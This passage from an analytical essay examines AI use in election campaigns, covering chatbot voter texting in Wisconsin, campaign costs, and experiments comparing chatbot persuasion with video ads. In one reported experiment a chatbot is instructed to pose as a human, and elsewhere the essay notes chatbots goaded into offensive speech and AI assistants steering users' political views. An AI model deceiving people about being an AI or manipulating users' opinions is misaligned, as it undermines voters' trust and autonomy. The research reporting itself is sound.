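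The AI Party, a local party with about 30 members, nominated a candidate called "AI Mayor" in the Tokyo governor's election that Anno also ran in. That candidate finished well outside the top five. The party's candidates for local office in Tama, in western Tokyo, had lost in 2019 and 2022, but it won a seat on a small-town assembly in northern Japan in 2024.

These candidates offered to let a machine make decisions, whereas Anno used AI to explain his platform and decided himself which suggestions to accept. Their results therefore don't show how an ordinary candidate with an AI-written leaflet would have done. To find out, researchers would have to compare similar candidates who did and didn't use AI, including those who lost. Gueorguieva and colleagues scored thousands of candidates for AI use and found that challengers used slightly more than incumbents, but they did not measure votes.

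### Dependence on AI companies' rules

A campaign that relies on a company's chatbot for outreach can suddenly lose it. In January 2024, a super PAC called We Deserve Better released Dean.Bot to support Dean Phillips, a Minnesota congressman challenging Biden for the Democratic nomination. The start-up Delphi had built the bot on OpenAI's technology. It answered voters' questions in an imitation of Phillips's voice and identified itself as an AI.

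OpenAI suspended Delphi's account within days, shortly before the New Hampshire primary on 23 January, and Delphi took the bot down. OpenAI said the developer had knowingly broken its rules against political campaigning and against impersonating people without their consent. The super PAC had asked Delphi to replace OpenAI's model with open-source software, which nobody can switch off remotely, but there was no time left. Phillips got about a fifth of the vote in New Hampshire and left the race in March.

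Nobody knows whether the bot would have changed this. The investor Bill Ackman had promised the super PAC $1 million, but it still couldn't replace its supplier in time, so a candidate with one volunteer has little chance of doing so. OpenAI later acted against Miller's chatbot in Cheyenne too. In both cases reporters had already drawn attention to the bot, so the publicity that makes a chatbot useful can also get it shut off.

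The companies' rules differ, and they change:

| Company | Rules on campaign use |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its October 2025 policy prohibits political campaigning, along with lobbying and election interference |
| Anthropic | It dropped a broad ban on campaign content in September 2025, but still prohibits deceptive or disruptive uses and the targeting of voters |
| Google | Its December 2024 policy has no general ban on campaigning, but prohibits misleading claims about democratic processes that are meant to deceive |

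OpenAI's rule, read literally, bars a candidate from asking ChatGPT to write a leaflet. But dozens of congressional candidates openly report paying for OpenAI subscriptions, so the company evidently doesn't enforce the rule against routine drafting. A small campaign can probably use ChatGPT for its emails without trouble, but would take a real risk by building its campaign around a public chatbot. Anthropic's rules are more permissive than OpenAI's about campaign writing, but stricter about the personalised targeting that large campaigns do.

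Chai and Crabtree describe a similar worry about a whole party, Team Mirai, whose policy chatbot ran on Anthropic's Claude. Online critics feared that voters' information could leak abroad. Some called the arrangement "digital colonialism", arguing that a foreign company's rules would limit what Japanese lawmakers could do. After the party released the chatbot's code, readers found that it had also set its own limits, in a list of terms on which the bot would not give detailed answers.

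Schneier on Security argues that OpenAI's restrictions probably deter little, since anyone can use widely available free models instead. Anyone can draft text with a free model, but running a reliable public chatbot on one takes someone who can set it up, pay for the computing and fix it in the last week of a campaign. Anno's engineers could do that, and a large campaign can hire people who can. Most first-time candidates have neither engineers nor the money to hire them.

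## A chatbot that texted voters in Wisconsin in 2026

Candidates without engineers can rent a chatbot from a firm that runs it for them. Defend Our Courts, a group that supports Democratic-aligned judges, hired one such firm, Convos, to text voters before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election on 7 April 2026. The group backed Chris Taylor, a liberal judge and former Democratic state legislator, against the conservative Maria Lazar.

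### How the texting worked

Joe Bachman, a cofounder of Defend Our Courts, got the idea for the chatbot less than two months before the election, after seeing that most residents did not know whom to vote for, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). Journalists on PBS Wisconsin attributed the lack of interest to low stakes, since liberals would keep their majority on the court whoever won.

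The group texted voters across the state whom it had identified as "undecided". It is unclear how it identified them. Polling more than a million people individually is impractical, so the group probably used the estimated leanings in a voter file and left out strong partisans. If so, many people on its list had already made up their minds.

The opening text introduced the sender as "a virtual assistant" and offered to answer questions about Taylor's record. Accounts differ on who sends such texts. In *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026), Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist, said that a person writes and sends the first one in almost all cases, and that the AI takes over when the voter replies. But *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*, in Campaigns & Elections, reports that Convos's AI agent sends the "starter texts" once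 the client has supplied its material. Both could be true if a person approves the wording and the software sends it. Sending the same sentence to a million people doesn't require an LLM, so the chatbot only became useful when a voter replied.

The chatbot answered from material that Defend Our Courts had supplied, which Deseret News lists as Taylor's voting history, her policy positions and details about the election. Tom Carroll, who runs Convos, told Wisconsin Public Radio that this made it different from ChatGPT and Gemini, which use LLMs to create new content. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes campaign texting agents as LLMs loaded with approved material, so the chatbot probably differed in its material, not its software. Limiting the material should reduce invented answers, but a voter who asked about Lazar could learn only what Taylor's supporters had chosen to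 provide.

### What the texts and conversations cost

The group and the company give different counts. The costs below assume that the effort cost $84,000 in total.

| | Defend Our Courts' count | Convos's count |
|---|---|---|
| Voters texted | more than 1.1 million | about 1.17 million |
| Replies or conversations | "over 10,000" | 21,316 |
| Share of voters texted | about 0.9% | 1.8% |
| Cost per text | 7.6 cents | 7.2 cents |
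| Cost per conversation | about $8 | about $4 |

Although 21,316 is "over 10,000", a group that knew the higher number would probably have used it. Convos may have counted a voter who replied on two days as two conversations, or included people who replied only to ask for the texts to stop.

The $84,000 is the least reliable of these figures because it comes from an aggregator page and not from either organisation, but it is plausible. GoodParty.org, which sells campaign tools to candidates in small races, charges 3.5 cents for an ordinary text, according to its *Text Messaging* price list. At that rate, ordinary texts to 1.17 million people would have cost about $41,000. The other $43,000 would then be the price of having a chatbot answer, or about $2 a conversation by Convos's count and $4 by the group's.

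People could have answered the voters for a similar price. If a worker earns $20 an hour and spends five minutes on each conversation, the labour costs $1.67 per conversation. But 21,316 conversations would take nearly 1,800 hours, or about 15 people working full time for the three weeks that the effort lasted. With the chatbot, Defend Our Courts didn't have to find and train them. Carroll also says that the chatbot replies within 30 seconds and in any language.

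### Why this is not the cost of a vote

Taylor won by about 20 points, a far bigger margin than 21,316 voters could have produced even if all of them had switched sides. Defend Our Courts had no comparison group, so it couldn't estimate how many votes the chatbot won. Comparing the people who replied with those who didn't wouldn't show the chatbot's effect, because people who question a stranger about a judicial election are already unusually interested in it.

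At $200 a vote, the rate for Senate advertising, $84,000 of television ads would have won about 420 votes. To match that, the chatbot needed to gain two net votes per 100 conversations using Convos's count of conversations, or about four using the group's. That is conceivable with so many voters undecided, but it is well above Kalla and Broockman's average of zero for ordinary campaign contact.

Even with a comparison group, the campaign might not have been able to measure the chatbot's effect. Among 1.17 million people, 420 votes is a change of 0.04 percentage points, and a poll of 5,000 people in each group can't reliably detect a difference much smaller than two points. In a better test, the campaign would take the voters who reply, send a random half of them to the chatbot, give the other half only the address of their polling place, and survey both groups.

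*Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that persuading a voter with a chatbot costs $48 to $75 in survey experiments, but the participants had already agreed to take part. In Wisconsin, more than 98 percent of the people the chatbot texted never started a conversation. Before the Wisconsin effort, Ethan Porter, a disinformation researcher at George Washington University, told The Spokesman-Review that outside experiments it would be "very hard to persuade people even to engage with these chatbots".

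### Which campaigns benefit at seven cents a text

In Wisconsin, the chatbot helped the side that already had more money. Taylor had raised over $3.4 million by early February, according to WisPolitics' *Taylor campaign* (2026). Later that month, WisPolitics' *Taylor touts her work with sexual assault, domestic violence survivors* put Lazar's tracked advertising at $142,000. Swing Left, which recruits volunteers for Democrats, told its supporters that Taylor needed direct contact with voters more than additional money.

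Most of the big conservative spenders stayed out of the 2026 race. A network of groups funded partly by the donor Richard Uihlein had spent $10 million on the 2023 and 2025 races (Vorpahl and Howell, 2026). In the last week of the race, one PAC bought $100,000 of advertising for Lazar, not much more than Taylor's supporters had spent on the chatbot.

A very small campaign has little use for such a chatbot. A city council candidate who texted 20,000 voters at the Wisconsin price would spend about $1,440, more than half of what the average council candidate spent in Fall River, Massachusetts, in 2025. The texts would start 180 to 360 conversations, which the candidate and a volunteer could handle in 15 to 30 hours. For $10 a month, GoodParty.org provides 5,000 free texts and manages the replies, so the same 20,000 texts would cost about $535.

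The chatbot makes more sense for a campaign that can pay for a few hundred thousand texts but not for staff. Texting 200,000 voters would cost about $14,400 and start 1,800 to 3,600 conversations, which would take 150 to 300 hours to answer by hand. Ace Parsi, a Democrat who ran for Congress in heavily Republican West Virginia, may have been in roughly this position. Parsi was "personally pretty against AI", the candidate told CBS News, but the campaign used chatbots to text voters, which let it talk to many more people than its staff and volunteers could.

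A richer rival can buy more of the same service. If the hypothetical $50,000 and $5 million campaigns from earlier each spent 5 percent of their budgets this way, the small one would send about 35,000 texts and the large one 3.5 million. Some organisations already text on that scale. RumbleUp, a texting firm, reports that its ten largest PAC and ballot-measure clients sent an average of 4.16 million messages each in 2024. At seven cents a text, that many messages would cost nearly $300,000.

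The large campaign's advantage ends only when it has texted every voter worth texting. In a council district with 20,000 voters, that costs $1,440. Cheap texting could therefore narrow the gap in local races, if the small campaign can get a voter file with mobile numbers. In a statewide race, few poor campaigns can afford to text everyone even once.

Volunteers still have more conversations than the chatbot did. In the 2025 Wisconsin Supreme Court race, a coalition of liberal groups knocked on over half a million doors, made more than 2 million calls and counted 136,000 conversations, according to America Votes (2025). The chatbot had 7 to 16 percent as many, and some of its conversations may have been only a message or two long.

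### Other vendors and crowded inboxes

Other firms report similar response rates. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political told Javaid that 5 to 10 percent of people respond to its texts, and that 10 to 20 percent of those go on to exchange ten or more messages. But he also said the firm had sent 2.5 million texts in 2026 and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one conversation per 100 texts. Both claims can be true if the firm texts each person several times, or if most replies never become conversations. Campaigns pay for every text, so the rate per text is better for estimating costs.

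Some firms won't sell AI conversations. Nathan Rifkin of Scale to Win, which works for progressives, said the risks outweigh the benefits, because a chatbot can give false information and people can goad it into saying "some pretty horrific things" in the candidate's voice. Josh Justice of Peerly, another texting company, called it unethical to use generative AI to communicate with voters. Santalucia has also noticed that Democratic campaigns are more cautious, while a Republican operative told Axios that AI agents that phone voters to persuade them are coming next. But the Wisconsin chatbot texted voters on behalf of a Democratic-aligned group. Convos had helped ten campaigns in 2025 and about 50 by July 2026.

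A candidate whose vendor refuses can use another, but a candidate without staff may struggle to supervise the chatbot. *aKillion & Subtext launch AI texting tool for campaigns* (Mitchell, 2026) describes IONCandidate, a tool that passes sensitive exchanges to human staff, which in a two-person campaign means the candidate.

Failing to handle replies can also be expensive. Carroll (2026), in *Campaign texting now routine; managing responses is not*, notes that many people ask for texts to stop without using the word "stop", and that a campaign may keep texting them from another number. Mishandling these requests can lead to penalties under the federal law on automated calls and texts. Carroll, who sells a product for managing replies, writes in Campaigns & Elections' *Political SMS Solved Scale. But Not Replies* that replies grow from hundreds to thousands until the staff can't keep up. This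 is a more serious problem for a campaign sending a million texts than for one sending 20,000.

The cost of a conversation is the price of a text divided by the response rate, so at 7.2 cents a text, a conversation costs about $4 if 1.8 percent of people respond and about $16 if 0.45 percent do. The response rate could well fall. The texting firm Prompt.io argues in *What's Actually Different About Texting in the 2026 Midterms* that the record volume of political texts in 2024 left many supporters harder to reach. Apple has also begun filtering unwanted texts out of people's main inboxes. One Cleveland woman told Javaid that she gets up to five political texts a day and is "super, super annoyed".

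When a campaign wins votes by texting, the annoyance it causes also hurts other campaigns that text the same people. The heaviest senders are mostly large organisations, so a school board candidate's only text of the year may reach voters who have already deleted four that day from groups they have never heard of. Jessica Alter, who cofounded Tech for Campaigns, said overuse had ruined political texting and that AI is "not best used to, like, rescue channels that people already hate".

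### How voters judge AI outreach

Even people who never reply may think worse of the sender. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, tested this with 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom. Each participant named a political issue that mattered to them, then read about a campaign that disagreed with them on it and wanted to contact them. The researchers randomly varied whether the contact would come from a human campaigner or an AI chatbot, and whether it was meant to inform or to persuade. Participants rated the outreach on scales from 1 to 7.

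| Difference in rating (points) | AI instead of human, US | AI instead of human, UK | Persuading instead of informing, US | Persuading instead of informing, UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to take part | +0.02* | −0.03* | −0.18* | −0.23 |
| Feeling that it threatens their freedom | +0.19 | +0.27 | +0.87 | +0.79 |
| Acceptability | −0.58 | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.57 |
| Positive impact | −0.44 | −0.31 | −0.30 | −0.31 |
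| Intention to avoid future campaign contact | +0.38 | +0.50 | +0.42 | +0.56 |
| Negative view of the organisation | +0.55 | +0.48 | +0.38 | +0.40 |

*Not statistically significant.

People found AI outreach less acceptable and thought worse of the organisation behind it, but were about as willing to take part as with a human. This fits what Convos cofounder Andrew Missey told Campaigns & Elections, that some people ask more questions when they know they are texting an AI. In the UK, people who usually avoid political conversations were relatively more open to the chatbot.

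Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found no sign that AI made persuasion seem even worse, although they had expected it to. In the UK, AI did less additional damage on several measures when the outreach was openly persuasive. The penalties for AI were larger among people who saw AI as risky.

The participants judged a description of a campaign rather than receiving its texts, and the campaign always disagreed with them. Undecided voters in Wisconsin might have minded less, and the ratings don't measure how people would vote. But even by Convos's count, people who don't reply outnumber those who do by more than 50 to 1, so a very mild reaction could matter. If the Wisconsin chatbot gained 420 votes from its conversations, putting off one in every 2,700 of the other recipients would have cancelled the gain.

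Campaigns may not be able to avoid the penalty by staying quiet about the AI. North Dakota and California require campaigns to tell people in the first message that they are texting with a virtual assistant, and New Jersey may soon require disclosure too.

In the experiment, part of the penalty fell on the organisation behind the outreach. In Wisconsin, that organisation was Defend Our Courts, so Taylor's campaign could tell reporters that it "can't control the activity of outside groups". A candidate with no outside group to send the texts would have to take the blame personally.

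## The cost of a vote: chatbots compared with video advertisements

Defend Our Courts knows roughly what each Wisconsin conversation cost, but not how many votes the conversations won. A year earlier, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, had measured how much a chatbot conversation persuades people and what it costs to start one. They estimated that persuading a voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with a video ad. The $48 to $75 that Hedrih reported comes from the same study, as published in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science*. The chatbot's cost advantage depends on one assumption about how well ads work outside a survey, and most of the experts the researchers consulted would probably have chosen a different number.

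### Two survey experiments

The researchers ran the first experiment in December 2024 on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They randomly assigned 5,150 Americans to four groups. The control group watched an unrelated video. Another group watched a three-minute video in which a teacher argued that undocumented immigrants should qualify for cheaper in-state tuition at state colleges. The other two groups exchanged messages with a chatbot, running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that argued for the same policy. The chatbot said it was an AI in one of these groups and posed as a human in the other.

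The chatbot's instructions, which drew on training material for door-to-door canvassers, were to keep each reply under 60 words, ask for the other person's view, name their feelings and try something else if an argument didn't work. The typical participant typed about 100 words and read about 260.

Immediately afterwards, support for the tuition policy was 15.5 percentage points higher among people who had talked to a chatbot than in the comparison group, and 15.7 points higher among those who had watched the teacher. Five weeks later, the gains had shrunk to 6.9 and 7.0 points. Having the chatbot pose as a human made no difference. About a third of participants skipped the follow-up survey, but the share was similar in all four groups, so dropouts probably don't explain the result.

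A three-minute video is much longer than a normal campaign ad, so in March 2025 the team repeated the test on 5,267 people, using real ads of 30 to 60 seconds and a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They also added two more issues, one a conservative cause.

| Gain in support over the comparison group (points) | Chatbot | Campaign ad |
|---|---|---|
| In-state tuition for undocumented immigrants | 20.3 | 19.1 |
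| Keeping the federal minimum wage at $7.25 | 12.5 | 9.7 |
| Transgender people's choice of restroom | 6.0 | 9.8 |

Averaged over the three issues, the ads and the chatbot did equally well, give or take about two points. On a finer five-point scale of agreement, the ads did slightly better. The second experiment had no follow-up, so the only evidence on how long the effects last comes from the tuition question and the three-minute video.

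### From survey results to dollars

The researchers assumed that chatbots and video advertisements each win over 5 more people in every 100, as measured by a survey five weeks later. This is about the average effect across the three immigration questions in the first experiment. Using the 7-point effect from the tuition question alone would lower every cost below by the same proportion, so the comparison would not change.

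The researchers then priced a video ad at $50 per thousand views, or 5 cents a view, which is about what political practitioners said campaigns had paid in the 2024 election. Google's data showed a lower price for non-skippable YouTube ads, $2.70 to $8.10 per thousand views. People in a survey have to watch the video but YouTube viewers can look away, so the researchers assumed that a real ad keeps only 1 percent of its survey effect. One percent of the 5-point survey effect is 0.05 points, or one persuaded person per 2,000 views, which cost $100.

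A campaign can't simply buy a chatbot conversation, because the voter has to agree to talk. The researchers tried three ways of finding people who would:

| How they found people | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Prolific's paid survey panel | $2.39 | $48 |
| Meta ads offering $1 to chat | $2.64 | $53 |
| Meta ads with no payment | $3.68 | $74 |

This estimate assumes that a conversation keeps the full effect measured in the survey, so it takes 20 conversations to persuade one person. At the $4 to $8 that a conversation cost in Wisconsin, persuading one person would cost $80 to $160.

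Running the LLM cost only about 5 cents per conversation. If it were free, the cost per vote with unpaid Meta ads would fall from $74 to $73. Nearly all of the remaining cost is for distribution.

Neither estimate includes the cost of making the message. This omission makes the ad look cheaper than it is if a small campaign would have to pay $20,000 or more to film it, but the difference is much smaller if the campaign can generate the video with AI.

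### How much of its effect an ad keeps

The 1 percent was the lowest answer in a survey of 12 academics and campaign practitioners. The researchers told them that a video had raised support for an immigration policy by 16 points, and asked what share of that increase would remain a day after people saw it as a YouTube ad. The median answer was 14 percent and the highest was 60 percent.

The study uses the lowest estimate of the ads' effect because real campaigns often have minimal effects and experts tend to overrate persuasion. It calls this estimate conservative. Using the lowest estimate does guard against overrating ads, but it also makes the chatbot look as good as possible in the comparison.

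With the other numbers unchanged, an ad's cost per persuaded voter is $1 divided by the share of the effect it keeps. That cost is $100 if the ad keeps 1 percent and about $7 if it keeps 14 percent, the median expert's figure. The chatbot is cheaper only if the ad keeps less than about 2.1 percent when the campaign recruits on Prolific, or 1.4 percent when it uses unpaid Meta ads.

The researchers gave the chatbot no such discount. The table shows what each method would cost if both kept the same share.

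| Share of the survey effect that survives | Video ad | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100 | $4,780 to $7,360 |
| 14% | $7 | $341 to $526 |
| 50% | $2 | $96 to $147 |
| 100% | $1 | $48 to $74 |

The published comparison uses the ad in the top row and the chatbot in the bottom row. A chatbot conversation costs as much as 48 to 74 ad views, so it has to persuade 48 to 74 times as many people per contact to match the ad's cost per person persuaded.

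A chatbot probably keeps more of its effect than an ad, because people who type replies are paying attention, while someone waiting for a YouTube video to start may not be. But the researchers' tests suggest that it loses some. When they offered $1 on Facebook and Instagram, 59 percent of the people who opened the chat sent no messages. Counting only conversations in which the user sent at least two messages raises the cost from $53 to about $73. The Meta ads also came from a university, which people tend to trust more than a campaign.

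The prices also come from different seasons. The $50 per thousand views dates from an election campaign, while the researchers bought their Meta ads in February and March 2025, when few campaigns were competing for space. If Meta's prices doubled in October, the $74 would rise to about $146. But at Google's lower prices, the video ad would cost only $5 to $16 per persuaded voter, even at 1 percent.

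The one good argument for the 1 percent figure comes from Sides and colleagues' estimate that Senate advertising costs $200 per vote. At 5 cents a view, that is one vote per 4,000 views, or half a percent of the survey effect, which is below every expert's answer.

Sides and colleagues counted votes, while Chen and colleagues measured opinions about tuition, restrooms and the minimum wage. Many people can come to like a tuition policy more without changing whom they vote for. Some of an ad's effect on opinions doesn't carry over to votes, and the same must be true of a chatbot's, so neither the $48 nor the $100 is the price of a vote.

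### Newer models and newer estimates

Chatbots have improved since, but the newest comparison with campaign videos doesn't include a new cost estimate. For *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested four newer LLMs on nearly 13,000 people in August 2025 and concluded that chatbots are now more persuasive than campaign ads.

| Gain in support (points) | Chatbot, March 2025 | Ad, March 2025 | Chatbots, August 2025 | Ad, August 2025 |
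|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-state tuition | 20.3 | 19.1 | 20.3 | 13.5 |
| Against a higher minimum wage | 12.5 | 9.7 | 13.6 | 5.9 |

The chatbots' scores hardly changed between March and August, while the ads' scores fell. The minimum-wage ad did not run in August because a technical fault showed viewers a blank page, so the 5.9 is its March result, adjusted to match the August participants. The tuition comparison is sound because people were randomly assigned to a video or a chatbot in the same experiment. But it is weak evidence that the newer models are much more persuasive than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, since the chatbot's lead came from a weaker result for the video.

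If the newer chatbots are 1.5 to 2.3 times as persuasive as a video, as the August figures imply, they would be cheaper than the ad if it kept less than about 2 to 5 percent of its survey effect. That condition is easier to meet than before, but the median expert estimates that the ad keeps 14 percent, which still makes the ad cheaper.

An experiment on the 2024 presidential race came closer to measuring votes. More than 2,000 Americans rated Kamala Harris and Donald Trump on a scale from 0 to 100, then chatted with an AI that argued for one of them. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the chats moved people by "a couple of percentage points", substantially more than he would expect from video ads. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports a larger shift of 3.9 points toward Harris among likely Trump voters after about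 six minutes of conversation.

If each point on that scale were worth one vote per hundred conversations, a vote would cost $120 to $184 at the 2025 prices with a 2-point shift, and $61 to $94 with a 3.9-point shift. Sides and colleagues estimate about $365 per vote for presidential television advertising. This is a better case for chatbots than the tuition study, but the conversion is generous, because someone who moves from 10 to 14 out of 100 on Harris is still going to vote for Trump.

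### How many votes each channel can supply

Chen and colleagues estimated how many people each method could persuade nationwide and concluded that video ads are much easier to scale up than chatbots. The costs in the last column are based on their prices.

| Channel | People reached | Persuaded voters | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone on Prolific's US panel | 110,000 | 5,500 | $263,000 |
| Paid-chat ads on Meta | 130 million | 57,000 | about $4.2 million |
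| One month of YouTube ads | 42 million | 21,000 | $2.1 million |

A campaign would almost immediately run out of people to recruit on Prolific. On Meta, 8,253 people saw the ad that offered $1, and 73 of them (0.9%) had a substantive conversation. At that rate, showing the ad to half of all American adults would produce about 1.1 million such conversations.

The Meta figure is higher than the YouTube one, which seems inconsistent with the conclusion. Per adult reached, the two are nearly equal, at roughly one persuaded voter in 2,000. But the YouTube figure is again based on the 1 percent estimate. At 14 percent, a month of YouTube ads would persuade 294,000 people, and a campaign could then buy another month.

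Only presidential candidates run nationwide, and other races have very few people willing to talk to a chatbot. In a House district with 500,000 adults, Prolific would have about 210 members, enough to persuade 11 voters. Showing the Meta ad to half the adults would cost some $8,000, start about 2,200 conversations and persuade about 110 more voters.

### Small budgets and channels that run out

A cheap channel that soon reaches its limit is worth more to a campaign with little money. The hypothetical campaigns from earlier have $35,000 and $4.75 million to spend on distribution. Suppose that ads win votes at $100 each without diminishing returns, and chatbots win them at $50 each, up to a limit set by how many voters will talk to one.

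| Most votes a campaign can win by chatbot | Small campaign's votes | Large campaign's votes | Ratio | Vote gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 350 | 47,500 | 136:1 | 47,150 |
| 500 | 600 | 47,750 | 80:1 | 47,150 |
| 10,000 | 700 | 52,500 | 75:1 | 51,800 |
| No limit | 700 | 95,000 | 136:1 | 94,300 |

With a limit of 500 votes, each campaign spends $25,000 on chatbots and gains 250 more votes than the same money would have won through ads. This increases the small campaign's votes by 71 percent and the large campaign's by half a percent. The ratio of the large campaign's votes to the small campaign's falls sharply, but the gap in votes does not change.

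The gap starts to grow once the channel can absorb more than the small campaign's entire $35,000, because only the large campaign can win the extra votes. If the channel has no limit, the ratio returns to 136:1 and the gap doubles.

This argument assumes that chatbots cost less per vote than ads. If ads cost $7 per vote, neither campaign should use chatbots. The argument also assumes that the two campaigns don't compete for the same few voters who are willing to talk to a chatbot. In practice, the larger campaign could advertise first, push up ad prices or win the same people back.

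Voters might become more willing to talk. In the experiment by Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, people rated their willingness to take part in campaign outreach at 3.58 out of 7 in the United States and 3.80 in the United Kingdom, slightly below the middle of the scale. They showed much more interest than people who saw the unpaid Meta ads, which started 55 conversations among 14,523 accounts. People may be more open to the idea than to an ad that interrupts them, or they may just be polite in surveys.

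If ten times as many people responded to the unpaid ad, a conversation would cost about 41 cents and a persuaded voter about $8. In the district with 500,000 adults, both campaigns could afford to show the ad once to half the adults, which would cost about $4,000 and persuade some 470 people.

In a state with 10 million adults, reaching half of them would cost about $78,000 and persuade around 9,500 people. The large campaign could easily afford this, while the small one could persuade at most about 4,200 people with its whole distribution budget. If repeat conversations also worked, the large campaign could pay for those too. As with cheap texting, poor candidates would gain most in small races and rich ones in large races.

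### Exposure and persuasiveness

Chen and colleagues' trouble finding people to talk to fits the broader argument of *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*. A message's total effect is the number of people who see it multiplied by its average effect on them. Some messages reach tens or hundreds of times as many people as a typical one, but hardly any are tens or hundreds of times as persuasive. An ordinary message with a huge audience will therefore usually have a larger total effect than a very persuasive one with an ordinary audience.

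If this is right, a small campaign can't make up for a lack of reach with better AI-written arguments. A message that is twice as persuasive as average but reaches 1,000 people has one-fiftieth the total effect of an average message that reaches 100,000. Most candidates get exposure by spending, though Péter Magyar showed in Hungary that it can come in other ways.

Chatbots might be the exception. Under Chen and colleagues' assumptions, a conversation persuades 5 percent of people and an ad view persuades 0.05 percent, so the conversation is 100 times as persuasive. If an ad instead keeps 14 percent of its survey effect in the real world, as the median expert estimates, the conversation is only seven times as persuasive, and the usual rule applies. The exposure argument, like the cost estimate, therefore depends on how much of its survey effect an ad keeps, which is unknown.

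Another reply is that exposure to chatbots is no longer scarce. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that hundreds of millions of people use general-purpose chatbots each week, sometimes to talk about politics. Hendrix (2026) notes in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* that millions use them to look up election information.

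Campaigns can't buy these conversations the way they buy YouTube views. A voter who asks ChatGPT about a Senate race is using OpenAI's product, and no candidate, rich or poor, controls its replies. Chen, Kalla and Le see a danger in somebody gaining control of such systems and using them for mass persuasion. That would give whoever did it an enormous advantage, but a campaign couldn't get it by spending more on advertising.

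*Risks from AI persuasion*, an older forum essay, argues that friends and partners probably shape people's views far more than any ad does. An AI companion or assistant might therefore influence its users a great deal through the time they spend with it, even if its arguments were ordinary. That influence, too, would belong to whoever runs the AI.

### Doubts about AI's effect on elections

In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Simon and Altay (2025) doubt that AI companions will change many votes. They point out that even long-term romantic partners seldom persuade each other to adopt new political views. People mostly choose partners who already agree with them.

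Simon and Altay argue that commentators have overestimated AI's influence on elections, in part because mass persuasion is hard by any method. In one experiment they cite, an eight-month campaign showed about 1.7 million persuadable American voters an average of 754 ads each and had only small effects on turnout. In another, researchers removed political ads from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 presidential election and found no effect on turnout or on how people felt about the candidates.

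They next argue that attention is the main bottleneck, because a voter already swamped with election messages has no time for more, whoever or whatever wrote them. They cite Chen and colleagues' 2025 results as evidence that chatbots face the same limit. They also argue that party loyalty, social identity and economic circumstances shape votes much more than any message does.

If Simon and Altay are right, AI does little to narrow or widen spending advantages, at least in national races. Campaigns that save money on production would spend it on more ads that hardly work. The 754 ads per voter also suggest a limit to what a rich campaign can gain by repeating itself, which would help its rivals.

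Some of their evidence is already out of date. They wrote in July 2025 that LLMs were not necessarily more persuasive than the best existing messages. That was before the August experiment in which chatbots beat a campaign video, and well before Hackenburg and colleagues' tests against expert humans. Neither result settles the point about attention, though, because the researchers paid the participants in both.

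Simon and Altay also rely on the fact that the disaster many people predicted for the 2024 elections did not happen. Linzer and Harper warn in *Countdown to the Midterms* (2025) that this "should not be mistaken for stability". By the Wesleyan Media Project's count, sponsors spent almost nothing on AI-made ads in 2024 and far more in 2026. The lack of visible effects in 2024 is therefore weak evidence about 2026, although nobody has shown that the later ads changed many votes.

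The essay is mostly about national elections, where voters hear from every side for months. Simon and Altay acknowledge that AI content could matter more where few messages circulate, as in many local races and primaries. They doubt that it would work better there than content made by people. But a candidate who could not otherwise afford an ad only needs the AI version to work better than no ad.

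## Targeting, message testing and voter data

An LLM can write a thousand versions of an advertisement in an afternoon, but a campaign still has to decide which to run and which voters should see them. Deciding well takes voter data and experiments on voters, which both cost money. This is the main reason to think that generative AI widens spending advantages. If every campaign can produce many messages, the advantage goes to those that can afford to test them and show the best ones to voters.

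In *Generative AI in Political Advertising* (2023), written when campaigns were only starting to use ChatGPT, LaChapelle and Tucker argued that only well-funded campaigns had been able to afford the digital teams that produce targeted ads in bulk, and that cheap AI tools would let small campaigns do the same work. The tools did make the ads cheap, but whether that helps a small campaign depends on how much targeting adds to an ad's effect.

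### How much targeting adds

Microtargeting means sending different messages to small groups or single voters, chosen from data about them. Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues measured its effect in survey experiments (*Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*, 2023). In the first phase, more than 23,000 people each watched one of many video ads, or read only basic information, about an immigration bill or a universal basic income. The researchers used their survey answers to train a model that predicted which ad would work best on which kind of person. They then showed over 5,000 other people either the ad the model picked for them, the ad that had done best overall, a random ad or no ad.

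*Microtargeting works, just not the way people think* (MIT News, 2023) reports that choosing the ad by a single trait, such as party affiliation, was up to 70 percent more effective than showing everyone the best ad. Adding more traits, up to four, brought no further gain. The benefit also depended on the issue. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) notes that even random ads changed opinions on basic income, while opinions on immigration clearly shifted only with targeting. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin quotes a less encouraging result from the same microtargeting study. Targeting people on different issues worked no better than showing everyone one good, pretested ad, although it clearly beat running ads with no testing or targeting.

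A single trait such as party is cheap to find out or estimate, but the first phase, testing the ads, is expensive. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) puts the cost of testing an ad at about $2.50 per person, so a test on 23,000 people would cost $57,500. The hypothetical small campaign from earlier has only $35,000 for all its distribution.

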